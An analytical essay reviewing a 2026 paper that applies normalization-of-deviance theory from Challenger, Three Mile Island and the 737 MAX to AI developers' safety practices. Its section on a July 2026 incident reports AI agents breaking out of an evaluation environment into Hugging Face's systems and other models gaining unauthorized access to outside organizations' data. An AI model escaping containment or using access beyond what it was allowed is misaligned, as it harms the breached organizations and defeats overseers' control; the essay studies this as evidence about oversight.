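*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument about the companies that build the most capable AI models. It takes four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and illustrates them with Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

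| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | Claimed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Engineers at Thiokol, NASA's contractor, had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competing companies and countries treat safety work as a delay |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | A model that passes its tests and causes no visible harm seems to prove the tests adequate |
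| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators could not tell what was happening in the reactor | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the aviation regulator | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Some of these comparisons are looser than others. Vaughan used "structural secrecy" to mean information getting lost between the layers of an organization, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island also faced confusing instruments. "Erosion" is an odd word for AI oversight, because Barkett and colleagues themselves describe the rules for AI as embryonic, and regulators can't have lost power they never had much of. Their oversight may still be just as dangerous as if it had weakened over time.

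The choice of cases limits what the argument can prove. Barkett and colleagues picked three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases show how drift works, "not how often they end in failure". Production pressure exists in almost any competitive business, so finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that a disaster is coming. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in all five industries it covered. But those studies applied Vaughan's concept, and studies that apply a concept will usually find examples of it.

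Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their argument. An engineer can measure the wear on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behavior in an AI model is a warning or normal. AI developers also think and publish much more about catastrophic risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the pressures remain, but admit that this is hard to verify. Their evidence, such as revised safety policies and the resignations of safety researchers, could equally come from organizations that are learning.

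They propose that researchers collect every version of the developers' safety policies and note when each rule became stricter or looser, to tell whether developers are learning or normalizing deviance. If developers are learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If they are normalizing deviance, rules should loosen over time, and the changes should follow competitors' moves.

This is better than waiting for an accident, but there can be good reasons to loosen a rule. A competitor's release can bring new information about safety, or the original rule may have been too strict. To reduce bias, the people judging whether a rule had loosened should not know when it changed. Barkett and colleagues also suggest studying the accounts of staff who have left. Those who resign in protest are more likely than their colleagues to think standards have slipped, so researchers would also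 need to hear from people who stayed.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that this prompted another developer, Anthropic, to check its own models' behavior. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' data.

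The incident put OpenAI's containment to a real test, and the containment failed. Anthropic's discovery supports Rehberger's argument more directly. Those three incidents were missing from the company's record until it looked, so it had known of no break-ins partly because it had not checked. Anyone who had taken that record as evidence of good containment would have been wrong.

Neither discovery shows that a developer had come to accept warning signs. That would require evidence that staff had noticed earlier, smaller escapes and judged them acceptable, as NASA did in its O-ring reviews. Without such evidence, the containment may have been inadequate from the start, like the wiring in the Deepwater Horizon's rebuilt valve. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that their concern is no longer hypothetical, but it is stronger evidence of what AI agents can do than of how a company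 comes to misjudge a risk. Fowler says the industry is already in a state of normalized deviance and asks when its "Challenger-moment" will come, which assumes that the worrying signs will end in disaster.

Developers later paused some of their work and then restarted it. The pauses count against the simplest version of the claim, that developers no longer react to warnings at all. They don't refute it entirely, because NASA also stopped flying to fix some faults while accepting others. The terms of a restart are better evidence than the pause itself. A developer is probably learning if it states beforehand what must change and lets outsiders confirm that it has. Resuming because a few weeks have passed or a competitor has released something would strengthen the normalization account. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring positive evidence of safety at each stage of a model's release,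 and giving the power to halt the release to people other than those who want to ship the model. Both recommendations could also apply to restarts.

The first months after an incident are a poor time to judge. Haunschild and colleagues found that drug firms focused more on safety after a serious error and then gradually shifted back, so a burst of caution would fit both explanations. It would be more informative to wait until a year or two has passed without a serious incident, then check which new precautions are still in use and have outside testers try to break the containment again.
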